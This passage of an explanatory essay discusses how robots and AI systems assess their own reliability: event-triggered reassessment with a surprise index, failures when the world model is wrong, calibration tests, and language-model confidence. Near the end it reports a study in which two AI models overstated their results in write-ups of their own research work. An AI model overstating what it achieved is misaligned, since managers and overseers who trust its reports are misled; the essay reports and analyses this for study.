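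The statistical tests also seem to treat several results from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. Participants often let the robot drive after a bad report. Conlon and colleagues suggest this might be a bias towards automation, but some of this apparent overreliance may have been sensible. Participants lost 0.1 points for each move they made by hand and 5 points for a failure. Making 30 moves by hand therefore lost them 3 points, which was worthwhile only if the robot was more than 60% likely to fail over that distance.

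People responded strongly to these reports, but in the pothole experiment, people without a cue barely reacted to the drone's displayed reliability. Conlon and colleagues taught their participants what the reports meant, tested them on it and gave them a fresh report before each task. The pothole display changed partway through a single job. These differences in method could explain the different responses, though nobody has compared the two kinds of display directly.

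### Reassessing during the task

A report calculated before departure can be out of date by the first corner. The obvious remedy is to repeat the simulations all the time, but this takes a lot of computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, use a quick check to decide when to repeat them. Unlike the pothole cue, which responded to what the user did, this check responds to what the robot observes:

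1. Before the task, the robot simulates it, stores where it should be at each moment and reports a score.
2. During the task, it compares each measurement with the stored prediction.
3. If any measurement is too surprising, it adds newly detected obstacles to its simulated world, repeats the simulations from its current position and reports a new score.
4. Otherwise, it carries on with the old score.

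The check uses the surprise index, the total predicted probability of results less likely than the one observed. It runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1. Suppose the robot is predicted to be 10 metres along its path, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is about 0.32 if the robot is at 11 metres, 0.05 at 12 metres and 0.003 at 13 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would ignore the 11-metre measurement and reassess after the 13-metre one.

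Conlon and colleagues tested the index 20 times in each of three conditions, first in simulation and then with a real wheeled robot. These are the averages:

| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot's model matches the world** | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| **Unexpected rough ground** | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| **Unexpected obstacle blocks the path** | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Each check took about 0.003 seconds, while each reassessment took about 46 seconds. A higher threshold kept the scores more accurate but led to more reassessments, so a designer has to decide how many needless ones are tolerable. With a threshold of 0.05, even a perfect model would trigger a reassessment in about 5% of independent checks. A one-minute drive with a check every second would then trigger about three needless reassessments, which would take over two minutes to compute. False alarms were probably rarer than this because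 consecutive positions aren't independent and the researchers deliberately made the simulated robot's predictions vague.

An earlier experiment suggests that the updated scores contain useful information. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated vehicle used its own scores to choose between three delivery points, with 100 attempts under each method. When craters and dust moved after departure, the vehicle made significantly more deliveries with event-triggered scores than with a single advance score or a random choice. When nothing moved, the event-triggered and advance scores did equally well. The test conditions were favourable, because the vehicle's model had exactly the right rules of movement and could be wrong only about where the obstacles were.

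There is less evidence that event-triggered reports help people. The 2024 paper describes ten demonstrations in which a box blocked the real robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the operator steered it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The operator was Conlon, the first author, so the demonstrations show that the equipment works but not how an ordinary operator would respond. (The score formula printed in the paper can't go below 0.5, although the paper reports lower scores. Taking the logarithm of the ratio first would fix it.)

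### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection to self-assessment is that the simulations come from the same model that produced the plan. If the model is wrong, the robot can follow a bad plan and still rate itself highly. For example, the drone that finds holes by looking for blue tarpaulins will find every hole in simulation if every damaged roof in its simulated town has a tarpaulin. It will then predict near-perfect results even for a real town where nobody uses them.

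Running more simulations doesn't correct an inaccurate model. After 10,000 runs, an estimated success rate will usually be within one percentage point of the rate the model implies, but that rate may be 50 points from the true one. Israelsen and colleagues accept that their scores rely largely on data from "the agent's own rendition of the task". They point out that a low score for the model or the solver can be a reason to doubt a high score for outcomes, but this helps only if the model and solver scores are sound.

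One approach is to look for signs that the system is operating in unfamiliar conditions. The surprise index does this for a robot's movements, and the skin-lesion AI's reliability score did it by comparing photographs with the AI's training data.

Such checks need measurements that don't depend on the faulty model. A surprise check on the Royal Majesty that compared the receiver's position with the planned route would have found nothing wrong, because the autopilot was keeping the receiver's estimated positions on that route. Comparing the receiver's position with the Loran-C position, or the expected water depth with the measured depth, could have revealed the error.

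Designers also have to choose the right things to monitor. The drone's position over the new town would be exactly as predicted, but a check on the number of tarpaulins would have caught the problem. If the drone predicted tarpaulins on 5% of roofs and detected none on 100, the probability of that result would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues directly track whether the assumptions behind a robot's design still hold, and use the results to estimate its chance of success. For the doughnut truck, one assumption might be that it fits on every road. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system has too many assumptions to list, and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. That is true, but a partial list can still catch common failures.

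A second model can also estimate the probability that a robot's initial prediction about a task is correct, as in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023). This could work well if the initial predictions go wrong in recognisable circumstances, but it is unlikely to help with kinds of failure that neither model covers.

The most convincing reply is to test the forecasts against real results. Suppose the truck makes one delivery on each of 500 routes. One delivery is far too few to measure its reliability on a route. But if it forecast a 90% chance of success on 200 of the routes and arrived on 178 of those, or 89%, its forecasts at that level look sound. A dispatcher then has some reason to believe a 90% forecast for a route the truck has never driven. Self-assessment can save trials in this way because users who have a good record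 of the forecasts across many conditions no longer need a long record for each condition.

Some of the old limits remain. The 500 trips must include the conditions the dispatcher cares about, so a summer record only weakly supports a forecast about snow. Very high forecasts are also hard to test, because it takes many trips to tell a 99.9% success rate from a 99% one.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for these tests. It measures only the truck's forecasts, not how well the truck drives. A truck that arrives on 90% of trips and always forecasts 90% has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as a truck that arrives on 10% and always forecasts 10%. The second truck is useless for deliveries, but its dispatcher can tell from the forecasts not to send it.

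### How well do AI models predict their own errors?

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage, but this number needn't come from any simulation of the task. Users therefore have to judge the number by its track record, above all by whether the model has been less confident when it was wrong.

In Xu and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was little help in choosing between human and AI answers. That result covers one small model on three kinds of question, so stronger models may do better.

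Warnings unrelated to a model's errors can be worse than no warnings. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and in effect marks 30 at random as doubtful. A user who checks only those 30 will find about six errors, which is no better than if she had picked 30 answers at random herself. But the warnings may also lead her to think the other 70 are safe, when about 14 of them are wrong.

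Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This will miss errors that the model repeats. GPT-6.2 Astra may have repeated the same errors on the questions it got wrong every time in *Humanity's First Exam*, but if its wrong answers varied between tries, the disagreement would have exposed them.

Users can misuse even a good confidence figure. In the 2025 study of lie detection, information about a model's accuracy and confidence didn't stop people from rejecting its good advice. In the grid-world experiment, people followed random reports. These opposite mistakes may both have occurred because people had no easy way to learn how reliable the reports were. A developer could display the model's track record beside each figure, for example by stating that the model was right on 83% of similar questions when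 it reported 90% confidence.

The reports AI agents write about their own long projects can also be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human technique.

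This failure differs from the drone's failure in forecasting how it would do in an unfamiliar town. The drone had no data from that town, whereas the models wrote their reports after running their experiments. A manager who read only the write-ups would have trusted the results too much, though a test with one task and two models can't show how often such overstatement happens. The researchers could detect the overstatement because they had an outside standard, the gain from the human technique.

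Doing work and judging it seem to be partly separate skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was that the agents misjudged how good research must be to merit publication. The study didn't measure the agents' stated confidence, but an agent with that fault is a poor judge of whether its own project has succeeded.

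Managers can test an agent's reports the same way as a truck's forecasts. They can give it some projects whose results they can measure independently and compare each claimed gain with the measured one. If the agent always claims about twice the true gain, they can halve its claims. If it claims twice the true gain on some projects and the correct gain on others, with no pattern they can find, they will have to measure each result themselves.
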